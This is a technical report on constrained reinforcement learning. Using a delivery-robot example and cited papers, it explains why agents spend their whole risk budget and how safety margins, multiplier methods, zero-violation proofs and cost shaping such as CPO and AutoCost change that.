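# Safety margins, constraint tightening and rewards for unused risk budget

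## Why an agent with a risk budget tends to spend all of it

A risk budget is a cap on the amount of harm an automated system may cause while it pursues a goal. Designers use one where they cannot forbid harm outright. A delivery service can rule out accidents only by making no deliveries, so someone has to decide what accident rate is low enough. The system is then instructed to do as well as possible at the task while keeping harm under the cap.

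Much of the formal work on agents with risk budgets comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A cap on harm sets the most that is acceptable, but it doesn't distinguish between amounts below that limit. If ten incidents and ninety incidents both fall under the cap, and the extra eighty bring slightly more reward, an agent built to maximise reward will accept them. Designers who want to keep the agent further from the cap have tried several remedies, including a stricter limit than the one they care about and a reward for unused risk budget. Whether a remedy lasts depends on what drives the agent to the cap.

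### Cost, budget and slack

*Cost* (c) is the measured or expected harm or risk that a plan incurs. The *risk budget*, or *limit* (d), is the total cost the agent is allowed to incur. *Slack* is d − c, and *exhaustion* means that slack is zero.

Suppose a delivery robot's operator tolerates d = 100 incidents per million trips, such as clipped kerbs or flattened bins. The robot can make more deliveries by driving faster and passing closer to things, but this also causes more incidents. If the best reward attainable with c incidents per million trips is 20√c, the robot can earn 100 with 25 incidents, 160 with 64, and 200 with 100. Each additional incident allowed raises the attainable reward by less than the one before, but always raises it, so the robot chooses c = 100 and leaves no slack in its risk budget.

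At c = 100, one more permitted incident would add about one unit of reward, because the slope of 20√c is 10/√c, which equals 1 at that point. Economists call this number the *shadow price* of the budget, and mathematicians call it the Lagrange multiplier. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), a paper on choosing whom to treat under a spending cap, also interprets the multiplier as a price per unit of cost. When the cap binds, the price is the one at which expected spending exactly equals the budget.

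The standard formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process an agent moves through a series of states, picks an action in each, and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for picking actions, possibly at random. A CMDP adds a second running total, the cost, and a limit on it:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

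R(π) and C(π) are the expected sums of reward and cost under the policy, usually discounted so that later steps count for less. Both are averages over many runs. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost therefore does not directly express compliance in each run.

### The boundary theorem

The robot's behaviour is an instance of a general result. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states it for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, where every stationary policy, meaning every rule that stays the same over time, is allowed. If at least one policy satisfies the limit, and no policy that would be best *without* the limit satisfies it, then every policy that is best *with* the limit has a cost of exactly d.

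The proof is by contradiction and mixes two policies. Suppose some best permitted policy leaves some of the risk budget unused. In the robot's case, say this cautious policy causes 64 incidents and earns 160. The second policy is the one the robot would adopt with no limit. By assumption it breaks the limit; say it causes 400 incidents and earns 400. It must earn strictly more than the cautious policy. If the two earned the same, the cautious policy would be an unrestricted optimum that respects the limit, which the premise rules out.

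Before each run, toss a biased coin. With probability w the robot follows the fast policy, otherwise the cautious one. Expected cost is then 64 + 336w and expected reward is 160 + 240w. Any w above zero earns more than 160, and cost stays within 100 as long as w is at most 36/336, or about 0.107. At that weight the mixture uses the full 100 incidents and earns about 186. So the cautious policy was not the best permitted one after all. The same argument defeats any policy with slack, however little slack it has. (186 is still less than the 200 the robot can get from its best policy at 100 incidents, but the proof only needs an improvement.)

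Fan and colleagues mix *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A weighted average of two occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy, and reward and cost are both linear in it. A single randomised policy therefore achieves the same average reward and cost as tossing a coin to choose between two policies.

In practice the policy is a neural network, which may be unable to represent the best policy. In that case the theorem does not apply directly. Fan and colleagues prove only that budget exhaustion carries over when the network can attain the constrained optimum. Whether trained agents spend their whole budget is an empirical question.

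Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, supply a good deal of evidence on it. They ran eight learning algorithms on simulated robots under a budget of 25 cost units per episode, with ten training runs for each algorithm and 500 million steps per run. In their task Point Goal, a small mobile agent collects goals in an arena full of hazards. At the easiest level the final policies looked like this:

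| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| PPOLag | penalises it through a learned multiplier | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | same, with a more responsive multiplier | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| P3O | raises a penalty while the agent violates the limit | 33.6 | 25.2 |
| FOCOPS | bounds expected cost in each policy update | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 33.2 | 24.8 |
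| PPOSauté | shows the agent its remaining budget | 33.9 | 94.0 |
| PPOCost | subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate | 27.1 | 10.2 |

Five of the seven algorithms that account for cost ended with a cost within 0.2 of the limit of 25. PPOSauté exceeded the limit. PPOCost, which penalizes every unit of cost and has no limit, ended far below 25.

In the reward column, PPO got only 2.3 more than PPOLag while incurring 75 more units of cost, and FOCOPS got more reward than PPO with a quarter of the cost. The extra risk was worth very little, but the agents still stayed at the limit, as the theorem would lead us to expect. The theorem assumes only that risk beyond the limit is worth something, however little.

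PPOLag's cost also stayed near the limit when the agent learned better. Tomilin and colleagues ran a smaller sweep on a harder task, Point Push, with three training runs per setting, and varied how far a single update could move the policy. PPOLag's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost went from 24.6 to 24.9.

### Where the theorem lapses

Sometimes the limit does not bind. If the robot's motor were so weak that even driving at full speed caused only 80 incidents, the robot would leave 20 unused, and the shadow price of the budget would be zero. Tomilin and colleagues found two tasks like this at their easiest level. Without a constraint, PPO still ended below the cost limit of 25, at 15.0 in Walker Pathway, where a two-legged walker steps around hazard patches, and at 20.2 in Humanoid Height, where a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling.

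When an unconstrained agent stays within the limit, training may simply not have found the higher-reward behaviour beyond it. In Humanoid Height, PPO stayed within the limit, but SAC, another unconstrained algorithm, exceeded it. In Walker Pathway, PPOLag and P3O got higher rewards under the constraint (8,974 and 9,137) than PPO got without it (8,262), so PPO had not found the unconstrained optimum.

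The theorem also requires that the agent be able to mix options. Suppose the robot must commit to one of three fixed routes, with 60, 90 and 130 incidents per million trips. It takes the middle one, earns about 190 and leaves 10 incidents of its budget unused, because no route has exactly 100. If the operator lets it drive the riskiest route on a quarter of its trips and the middle route on the rest, the average rises to 100 incidents, which uses the whole budget, and the reward rises to about 199. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), on systems that pay for measurements before they make a prediction, uses the term "randomization gap" for the difference between what a hard budget and an average budget can achieve. This kind of slack arises because the agent has few options. Nobody chose its size, and adding options would usually shrink it.

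The same paper warns against assuming the converse of the theorem. A greedy policy can use up its whole risk budget and still be strictly worse than the best available policy, so reaching the limit does not show that an agent used its budget well.

The remaining exception is training that stops short of the optimum, which happens because of how most of these algorithms enforce a limit.

### The multiplier, and how risk below the limit becomes free

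Most of them do it with a penalty whose size they learn. Instead of solving the constrained problem head-on, a *Lagrangian method* has the agent maximise

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is the current charge per unit of cost. The method then alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current λ, and it corrects λ in the light of the policy's cost:

new λ = the larger of 0 and [old λ + α × (C(π) − d)]

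with α a small step size. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a rule of this form: the multiplier rises when the policy violates the constraint and otherwise falls. It can never go below zero, since a negative charge would pay the agent to cause harm.

In the robot example, with a charge of λ per incident, the robot maximises 20√c − λc, so the best c is (10/λ)². If the charge starts too high, at 1.25, the robot causes 64 incidents and has 36 to spare. With α = 0.005, the update lowers the charge by 0.18 to 1.07, and the robot moves up to about 87 incidents. The next update lowers the charge to about 1.007, and the robot causes nearly 99. The charge is approaching 1, the shadow price at the limit, and almost no slack remains after two updates. This is how the rule is meant to work, since it takes slack to mean that the charge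 is too high and cuts the charge until the slack disappears.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the multiplier as integral control, meaning that it adds up past errors, and the cost limit as "a setpoint which the system should maintain." A cost below the limit is therefore also an error to correct, just as a thermostat set to 20 degrees heats a room that is at 17. Integral control also tends to overshoot, because the sum of past errors takes time to shrink, and *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) notes that the cost oscillates around the budget as a result. Stooke and colleagues damp these oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current error and its rate of change. In the equation they analyse, this does not change where the system settles.

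So far the robot has adjusted to each new charge immediately, but a neural network learns more slowly. If the robot had stayed at 64 incidents, the charge would have dropped by 0.18 at each update and reached zero at the seventh. From then on, the training objective would be reward alone. Incidents up to the hundredth would carry no charge, and neither would the hundred-and-first until the next update took it into account.

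*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a multiplier of zero below the cost limit d does not depend on a poorly chosen step size. If the policy is held fixed and the method's minimisation is solved exactly over multipliers between 0 and some maximum, the solution is 0 for any cost below d and the maximum for any cost above d. Adding a quadratic term turns this jump into a ramp, but the ramp still starts at d, so a policy below the limit receives no penalty.

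The penalty can also start before the agent reaches its cost limit, d. Yu and colleagues add the policy's mean cost to a second average that gives more weight to high-scoring runs, and their penalty applies once the sum exceeds d, which can happen while the mean cost is still well below d. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* has a threshold with a similar effect. Neither change guarantees that the agent will leave any budget unused. Yu and colleagues show that, in the simplified setting their proofs cover, a suitable penalty strength makes their method settle at the ordinary constrained optimum, with cost exactly d. Starting the penalty earlier changes how the agent approaches the limit, but may not change where it stops.

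### Slack that better training erases

Once the multiplier reaches zero, only the pursuit of reward pushes an agent's cost up towards the limit, so an agent whose learning stalls stays below it. Tomilin and colleagues saw this with SACLag, which combines SAC with a multiplier. It finished at a cost of 5.4 in Point Goal and 0.4 in Ant Velocity, against a limit of 25. PPOLag used most of the budget on both tasks and got more reward.

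At the hardest level of Walker Pathway, PPOLag ended with a reward of about 2,076 at a cost of 14.8, while unconstrained PPO reached 11,025 at a cost of 36.7. More reward was plainly available nearer the limit. When Tomilin and colleagues first trained agents without a constraint and then imposed one, the agents used more of the budget. The earlier agents had left more of the budget unused because of the order of training.

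Fan and colleagues regard such slack as a defect and built a method to remove it. They first calculate how much reward the unused budget could bring. If a small policy change that raises cost also tends to raise reward, the agent can convert a fraction of its slack into reward and still remain under the limit. For the robot at 64 incidents, the slope of the reward curve is 1.25 per incident. Using half of the 36 spare incidents should therefore add about 22.5 to the reward, and the exact figure, 20√82 − 160, is 21.1. Where reward and cost do not rise together, using up the slack gains nothing.

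*Boundary-seeking policy gradient* splits each training step into two parts. The first follows the direction that improves reward fastest, after removing whatever would change the cost, so the agent gets better at its task while its risk stays roughly constant. The second depends only on the distance between the cost and the limit d. It pushes cost down when cost is above d and *up* when cost is below d, and the upward push is stronger when there is more slack. The ordinary multiplier provides no such upward push, because once it reaches zero, more slack has no effect on it. Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and some regularity conditions, cost converges to the limit from either side. The proof does not extend to the practical version, which uses noisy samples.

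They compared the practical version with two existing algorithms, CRPO and ESPO, on one task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a navigation problem from a widely used benchmark suite. Both baselines settled at costs well below the limit, while the new method earned the highest reward and kept its cost close to the limit. They also reported the absolute gap between cost and budget, treating a smaller gap as better, so an agent that leaves much of its budget unused scores badly on this measure.

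A single task is weak evidence for ranking algorithms, and Fan and colleagues do not claim a ranking. CRPO stopped well short of the limit in their experiment, but in the *CRAX* version of Point Goal it finished at 24.8 against a limit of 25. The environments and implementations both differ, so it is hard to say why the slack nearly disappeared, but it cannot have come from CRPO alone. A designer who had seen only the first result and counted on CRPO to be cautious would have been relying on something specific to that set-up.

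### Planned, estimated and real cost

An agent can use up its risk budget only as measured by the cost that its constraint limits, and "cost" can mean three different quantities. *Planned* cost is the harm that the agent's model predicts from its chosen policy. *Estimated* cost is the harm from that policy as estimated from sensors, logs and learned predictors. *Real* cost is the harm that occurs.

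A robot that has used its full budget of 100 incidents by its detector's count may actually be over or under budget. If the detector misses one incident in five, the robot really causes 125. If instead a fifth of the logged incidents are false alarms, it causes 80, which leaves the operator 20 incidents of unintended slack that a better detector would remove.

Fan and colleagues note that an agent's true distance from the limit cannot be observed directly during training, so their practical method estimates it from a learned cost predictor plus a correction from recent runs. They call this a heuristic and do not claim that it is unbiased in general. In *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, the budget counts every step of an episode equally, but the learned cost predictor discounts later steps, so the method must convert the budget into the predictor's units before comparing the two.

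Chance can also push a robot over its budget, even with a perfect model and perfect sensors. If its expected cost is exactly 100 incidents per million trips and incidents are independent, it will cause more than 100 in slightly under half of all batches of a million trips. Limiting the expected cost to 100 therefore doesn't give an operator who meant "never more than 100" that guarantee.

### Three tests for a design

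The *true limit* is the highest real cost that the designer is willing to accept. The *effective limit* is the level at which the agent's own constraint stops it, which the designer may set below the true limit. Any design meant to keep an agent away from its true limit raises three questions.

1. **Does the agent still use everything its effective limit allows?** Under a plain budget of 100 the robot does. If the operator lowers the figure to 80 and changes nothing else, the theorem applies to 80 just as it did to 100.
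2. **Does slack survive when reward grows?** Let deliveries become twice as valuable, so that the best reward at cost c is 40√c. The robot under a plain budget stays at 100 incidents, but the shadow price doubles from 1 to 2. A robot that for some reason had stopped at 64 was forgoing 40 units of reward, and now it forgoes 80. Slack that rests on a fixed payment, or on the agent's failure to notice an opportunity, comes under more strain as the opportunity improves.
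3. **Does real cost stay under the true limit when the estimates are wrong?** With a detector that misses one incident in five, the plain budget fails by 25 incidents. An effective limit of 80 would put real cost at exactly 100, even though the robot still uses up every incident it believes it has.

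## Stricter limits in constrained reinforcement learning

The simplest way to keep an agent below a limit is to give it a lower one. The designer chooses a margin m and writes d − m where the constraint used to have d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d − m

The true limit stays at d, and the effective limit becomes d − m. With m = 19, the delivery robot may cause 81 incidents per million trips. It causes all 81 and earns 20√81 = 180, so the operator gives up 20 units of reward for 19 fewer incidents.

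### What a margin costs

The shadow price gives a quick estimate of that loss. At a limit of 100 incidents, it is 1 unit of reward per incident, so the estimated loss for a margin of 19 is 19 units. The real loss is 20, because the shadow price rises as the limit falls, reaching 10/9, or about 1.11, at 81 incidents. The error grows with the margin. A margin of 36 reduces reward by 40 units, against an estimate of 36, and a margin of 75 reduces it by 100, against an estimate of 75. The shadow price at d underestimates the loss from a margin as long as each extra incident allowed adds less reward than the one before.

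Mixing two policies gives an upper bound. Suppose the operator also has a cautious policy that causes 25 incidents and earns 100. If the robot drives cautiously on 19/75 of its trips, about a quarter, and follows its best policy for the true limit on the rest, it averages 81 incidents and earns about 174.7. The best policy under a limit of 81 must earn at least that much, so the margin costs at most 25.3. In general,

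loss ≤ m × (R* − R₀) / (d − c₀)

where R* is the best reward at the true limit, and R₀ and c₀ are the reward and cost of the cautious policy. The bound is loose when d − c₀ is small, that is, when even the cautious policy runs close to the limit. Most of the proofs discussed below rely on some version of this formula, and it explains why their guarantees weaken in the same circumstances.

### The objection that tightening only moves the edge

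A sceptic can argue that the operator has bought nothing with those 20 units:

1. The agent has no reason to avoid cost below its effective limit.
2. Tightening changes the number in the constraint and leaves everything else as it was.
3. So the agent will use up the new limit just as it used up the old one.
4. Whatever made it bad to use up the old limit makes it bad to use up the new one.

The agent is not penalized for cost below the limit, and the boundary theorem holds for any limit that binds, so the agent will also incur cost up to a stricter limit if that limit binds. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) supports this with experiments on simulated navigation tasks, using two algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, which learns a multiplier, and CPO, which checks the constraint afresh at each policy update. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost per episode settled at 0.5.

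The last step is weak because whether it holds depends on why the operator wanted a limit. Suppose a contract requires the operator to pay a fine whenever actual incidents exceed 100 in a million trips. If incidents are independent, a robot with an expected cost of 100 exceeds 100 incidents in about 47% of million-trip batches, and one with an expected cost of 81 does so in about 2%. The robot still uses its whole allowance, but the contract's threshold has not moved, so the operator avoids about 96% of the fines by giving up a tenth of the reward.

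By the same reasoning, a margin of 19 is also enough to cover errors in the count, as long as the detector misses no more than 19% of incidents.

The objection is stronger when harm is graded, so that every incident matters and the limit of 100 was chosen only for convenience. If each incident does harm worth 2 units of reward, the net value of the robot's work is 20√c − 2c, which is 0 at 100 incidents and 18 at 81. The stricter limit helps by preventing 19 incidents, but the highest achievable net value is 50, at 25 incidents. The robot still causes the 26th through 81st incidents, although each adds less reward than harm. In this case, the complaint about the old limit also applies to the new one, though expected harm has fallen.

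The operator could set the limit at 25, but would have to know the reward curve to find that number. If deliveries became twice as valuable, the best limit would rise to 100. A fixed limit does not adjust to such changes, because it does not specify how bad each incident is.

A stricter limit still works well when reward grows. If deliveries are worth twice as much, the margin reduces reward by 40 units instead of 20, but the robot still stops at 81. It can get around the limit only by finding plans whose cost the detector underestimates, which becomes more likely as it searches more plans. But the larger loss of reward gives the *operator* a reason to relax the limit.

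### Margins in proofs of zero violation

A learning agent must estimate the cost of its policies from experience, and its estimates are least accurate at the start. To prove that such an agent stays within its limit, researchers therefore tighten the limit by at least the estimation error.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, worked with problems small enough to list every state and action. Their agent runs for K episodes of H steps each, and initially knows neither the rewards and costs nor where its actions lead. For each action in each state, it computes a pessimistic cost:

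pessimistic cost = average observed cost + (1 + H × S) × √(Z/N)

S is the number of states, N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, and Z is a logarithmic term that sets the confidence level. The added amount halves each time N quadruples. It is large when there are many states, because the agent must also allow for errors about where it will end up. For reward, the agent does the opposite and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions to encourage it to try them.

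The agent also starts with one policy that the designer knows to be *strictly safe*, meaning that its cost c₀ is below the limit. For the robot, this could be the cautious policy with 25 incidents. The robot repeats this policy until its pessimistic cost falls below 62.5, the midpoint between 25 and 100. From then on, the robot may run any policy whose pessimistic cost is at most 100, and it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. A faster policy with an estimated cost of 90 and an uncertainty of 15 has a pessimistic cost of 105, so the robot may not use it. After four times as much relevant experience, the uncertainty falls to 7.5 and the pessimistic cost to 97.5, so the robot may use it. The margin therefore differs between policies and is widest for those with which the robot has the least relevant experience.

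The proof needs the strictly safe policy for two reasons. First, before the agent has any data, the uncertainty is so large that no policy passes the pessimistic check, so the agent has to start with a policy the designer already trusts. Second, that policy's true cost must be below the limit of 100. If it were exactly 100, its pessimistic cost would stay above 100 however often the agent ran it, and the agent could never certify that policy, let alone a more ambitious one.

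Liu and colleagues prove that, with any probability below 1 that the designer chooses, no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit. The total reward lost over K episodes grows as √K/(d − c₀), so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Most of the earlier algorithms in their comparison have the same √K growth in lost reward, but their violations also grow as √K.

The second algorithm covers the case where the designer knows that a strictly safe policy exists, and knows its cost, but doesn't know which policy it is. It uses an ordinary multiplier with a limit of d − m_k, where the margin m_k shrinks roughly as 1/√k with the episode number k. At first the margin may be so large that no policy satisfies the tightened constraint, and the agent can exceed the true limit. But the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long the agent runs, because the accumulated margins cancel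 the accumulated errors. Early violations count for less in this total because later episodes below the limit can offset them.

Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, used a shrinking margin for an agent that runs without episodes and has a limit on its long-run average cost. The margin at time t is proportional to √(ln t / t). They point out that if the margin shrinks too fast, the proof can no longer bound violations, and if it shrinks too slowly, the agent gives up more reward than it needs to.

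In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022) extend the approach to problems with too many states to list, using a neural network or similar function to represent the policy. They tighten the constraint by a fixed amount and assume that some policy satisfies the original constraint with a known margin φ. The algorithm caps the multiplier at 2/((1 − γ)φ), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. The cap is higher when φ is smaller, because the agent may then need a larger penalty to stay within the limit. They prove zero violation and convergence to the neighbourhood of the best policy, but their experiments are only a first check on a randomly generated problem.

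"Zero violation" means different things in different papers. For the algorithm with a known safe policy, it means that no episode has an expected cost above the limit. Agarwal and colleagues say in a footnote that an agent with zero violations can still break constraints early in learning, and that the term should be read as a fixed total of violations whose average approaches zero as the run gets longer. An operator who cannot tolerate early violations needs the stronger, per-episode guarantee.

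Even the stronger version limits only expected cost. The margin in these proofs covers what the agent has not yet learned about its costs, but not random variation in the costs themselves.

Such a margin also disappears over time. As the robot gathers data, the uncertainty about each plan shrinks, so plans with more expected incidents pass the check. The agent eventually approaches the best policy for the true limit, which uses all 100 incidents. Liu and colleagues want this, because they measure success by how little reward the agent loses compared with that policy. For an operator worried about graded harm, the proofs guarantee slack only while the agent is still learning.

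### Margins that shrink in step with the error

Letting good episodes offset bad ones can hide harm. If the robot causes 110 incidents in one batch and 90 in the next, its net violation is zero, but it exceeded the limit of 100 in the first batch. *Strong violation* adds up only the excesses, so it would be 10 here. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives examples where this stricter count is the right one, such as automated anaesthesia, where later caution cannot undo a dangerous dose.

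Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines a shrinking margin with two terms that damp the oscillations typical of multiplier methods. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, and the other discourages large multipliers. The analysis rests on a pair of inequalities for each episode t after an initial period:

reward lost ≤ error terms + (H/Ξ) × m_t

violation ≤ the larger of 0 and [error terms − m_t]

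Ξ is the slack of the best strictly safe policy the proof can assume, and m_t is the margin in episode t. The error terms differ slightly between the two lines, but both come from imperfect learning and the damping. Each unit of margin lowers the bound on violation by one unit and raises the bound on lost reward by H/Ξ. The H/Ξ term is the mixing bound from the robot example, with H as the most reward an episode can contain.

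Under the strong count, a large margin in one episode cannot make up for a small one in another, so m_t cannot shrink faster than the error. The slowest-shrinking part of the error falls as t to the power −1/6, and Zuo and colleagues shrink the margin at the same rate, with an extra logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, halving the margin takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a margin that shrinks as 1/√t.

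FlexDOME's total strong violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T grows, but its total lost reward grows as T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 units over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for several methods whose loss grows as √T. However, those methods' strong violations also grow as √T, and their guarantees apply to an average over all the policies tried, while FlexDOME's guarantee covers the agent's final policy.

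"Nearly constant" can still be a very large number. The proof uses the worst case for every episode until the margin is small enough to fit, and the number of those episodes grows with the ninth power of H. For H = 5, that factor alone is about two million.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and episodes of five steps, using five random seeds. FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while two other multiplier methods oscillated and kept accumulating violations. FlexDOME also worked when the agent could see the limit only through noisy samples. With a fixed limit, it earned slightly less reward than the stronger of the other two methods. Severe oscillations returned when Zuo and colleagues removed the damping terms, so the margin was not enough by itself.

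The experiments used the theoretical margin multiplied by 10⁻⁵ because the full margin was too conservative. They show that a small, shrinking margin can work in practice, but they do not test the margin for which the theorem holds. A designer copying the method would have to find a workable size by experiment.

### The cost of certifying a policy near the limit

A plan just under the limit is much harder to certify than one well below it. Suppose the operator will approve a plan only once its recorded incident rate is two standard errors below 100. If the plan's real rate is 81, that takes about 0.9 million trips. At a real rate of 95 it takes about 15 million, and at 99 nearly 400 million. The number of trips grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so using the last few incidents of the budget safely takes far more evidence. Choosing a plan with a rate of 81 gives up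 reward but lets the operator approve it early.

The slack of the starting policy also determines how fast an agent can learn. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes this slack, written here as s, from the largest slack any policy could achieve, written as ρ. The paper calls both margins, but this report calls them slack. With a limit of 100 incidents, s is 10 if the operator's starting policy causes 90, and ρ is 75 if the robot could get down to 25 while still delivering.

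Slack matters because the agent tests new policies by mixing them with a safe one. Let w be the pessimistic cost of a candidate policy and c₀ the cost of the safe policy. When w is above the limit, the agent runs the safe policy with probability

(w − d) / (w − c₀)

and the candidate otherwise. If the candidate's pessimistic cost is 190 and the safe policy's is 90, this probability is 0.9, so the robot tries the candidate one time in ten. With a safe policy at 25, the probability falls to about 0.55, and the robot can try the candidate almost half the time. In both cases the expected cost is at most 100.

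This satisfies the constraint in every episode only because the coin toss counts as part of the policy. When the toss selects the candidate, the robot may drive in a way that would cause 190 incidents per million trips. An operator who objects to even one dangerous run would not accept this as zero violation.

Zuo and Stradi propose an algorithm, MA-OPS, that first searches for a policy safer than the original safe policy. During the search, it mixes candidate policies with the original one to stay within the limit. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest attainable slack and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of the policy it has found, and it stops searching once the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. It then uses the new safe policy as the fallback while it optimizes the real objective.

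Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm's total loss over T episodes grows at most as √T/ρ + 1/(sρ). If it kept the original safe policy, the bound would be √T/s. With s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.75 on a normalised scale and T = 10,000, the bounds are about 147 and 1,000. The starting policy's small slack, s, affects only the loss from the search, 1/(sρ), which does not grow with T.

They also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can do better in its dependence on T, s and ρ. One part of the proof compares two situations that the agent cannot tell apart within T episodes. An attractive action has a cost exactly at the limit in the first situation, and above it by an amount proportional to 1/√T in the second. Because the agent might be in the second, it must hold back even in the first, where the action is safe. The other part shows that an agent with little slack learns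 slowly, because it can rarely try the actions that would show it where there is more slack.

A stricter limit therefore makes safe learning harder. A margin of m reduces both s and ρ by m. With m = 5, the robot's s falls from 10 to 5 and its ρ from 75 to 70, so the search term 1/(sρ) more than doubles. With m = 19, the starting policy, at 90 incidents, is no longer allowed, and the operator has to find a safer one before the robot can begin. A designer can reduce the difficulty by letting the robot learn in simulation or by tightening the limit only after training.

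### Putting the margin into the cost

A designer can also leave the limit alone and count more things as cost. If Δ is an extra cost that is never negative, the constraint becomes

C(π) + Δ(π) ≤ d

which is the same as C(π) ≤ d − Δ(π). The margin is now Δ(π), and it depends on how the agent behaves. The robot's operator could count each pass within a few centimetres of a kerb as a fifth of an incident. A robot that gives kerbs more room then has more of its budget left for real incidents. This answers part of the sceptic's case, since tightening of this type changes more than the number in the constraint: it gives the agent a reason to prefer some ways of using its budget over others.

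*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that limits cost while improving reward. At each update, CPO looks for the policy that most improves reward among those close to the current one, subject to a prediction that cost will stay within the limit. The prediction is approximate, so a single update can overshoot the limit. As a "factor of safety", the paper adds an extra term to the cost, whereas a safety factor in engineering is a multiplier. In the paper's tasks, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. The extra term is the probability, according to a model learned during training, that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The agent is therefore penalized for approaching danger as well as for being in it.

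"Constrained Policy Optimization" describes training simulated agents to run in a circle wider than the permitted area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. On the circle tasks, the constraint applied to the true cost plus an extra term. CPO brought this combined cost almost exactly to the limit, so the agents still used nearly all of the budget as the constraint measured it. When only the true cost was measured, the extra term almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. These errors were small enough that CPO came close to satisfying the true constraint even without the extra term.

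Achiam and colleagues also tried to make a multiplier method cautious by starting the multiplier at 1,000. Their two point-mass agents then stayed within the limit but could lose substantial reward. They argue that this caution would not last, because the multiplier falls while the agent is safe. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with a multiplier method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost shot up before the multiplier could adjust. Unlike a high starting multiplier, a stricter limit still applies at iteration 350, though a slow multiplier may enforce it late.

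When the true limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, no policy can meet a stricter limit. He and colleagues studied this case because neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reached zero cost when given a limit of zero. They first tried limits of −0.1 and −1.0. CPO reached nearly zero violations at −0.1 and zero at −1.0, but lost a great deal of reward. PPO-Lagrangian did no better than it had with a limit of zero.

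The difference comes from how the two algorithms respond to an impossible constraint. When CPO cannot satisfy the constraint, it ignores reward and makes an update that only reduces cost. A limit of −1.0 keeps it in this recovery mode permanently. In a multiplier method, the limit affects the policy only through the size of the multiplier, and changing d from 0 to −0.1 makes each increase in the multiplier only slightly larger. In theory, an impossible limit would eventually drive the multiplier high enough to outweigh reward, but this did not happen during training. He et al. attribute the failure to the penalty staying about the same at each update.

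Neither outcome is much evidence about the effect of lowering the limit from 100 to 81, because a robot can meet a limit of 81. CPO would not need to stay in recovery mode, and the multiplier would settle at a finite value.

They then looked for a better cost function. One version assigned a cost to every step that brought the agent closer to the nearest hazard. With it, CPO reached zero violations but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with good reward. A version that also assigned negative costs to steps away from hazards failed with both algorithms, because these made the total cost negative and a limit of zero meaningless. None of the hand-made versions gave both zero violations and good reward.

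AutoCost automates the search for the extra cost, which a neural network with 41 parameters computes from the agent's hazard sensor readings. The procedure starts with 50 random networks. It adds each network's output to the true cost and trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the sum. It then keeps the 10% of networks that led to the fewest true violations, changes them at random to produce the next generation, and repeats. Once more than 10% of the networks lead to zero violations, it selects among those by reward.

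The search used a single task, in which a simple wheeled robot drives to goals past hazard patches. He and colleagues then tested the winning network on three tasks not used in the search, with a box to push or pillars to avoid. Both algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, reached zero violations in all four tasks, with five random seeds each, but earned less reward than without the extra cost. Both also reached zero with a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian both learned the task and reached zero violations, while CPO failed to learn the task with or without the extra cost. They caution that the network depends on features of the benchmark and that other algorithms might need a more conservative network.

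The winning network penalizes the agent for being next to a hazard, which in effect puts a ring around each one. Rings set by hand also produced zero violations when they were wide enough, but they reduced reward much more. They also required knowing each hazard's size and the agent's distance from it at every step, whereas the learned network used only sensor readings.

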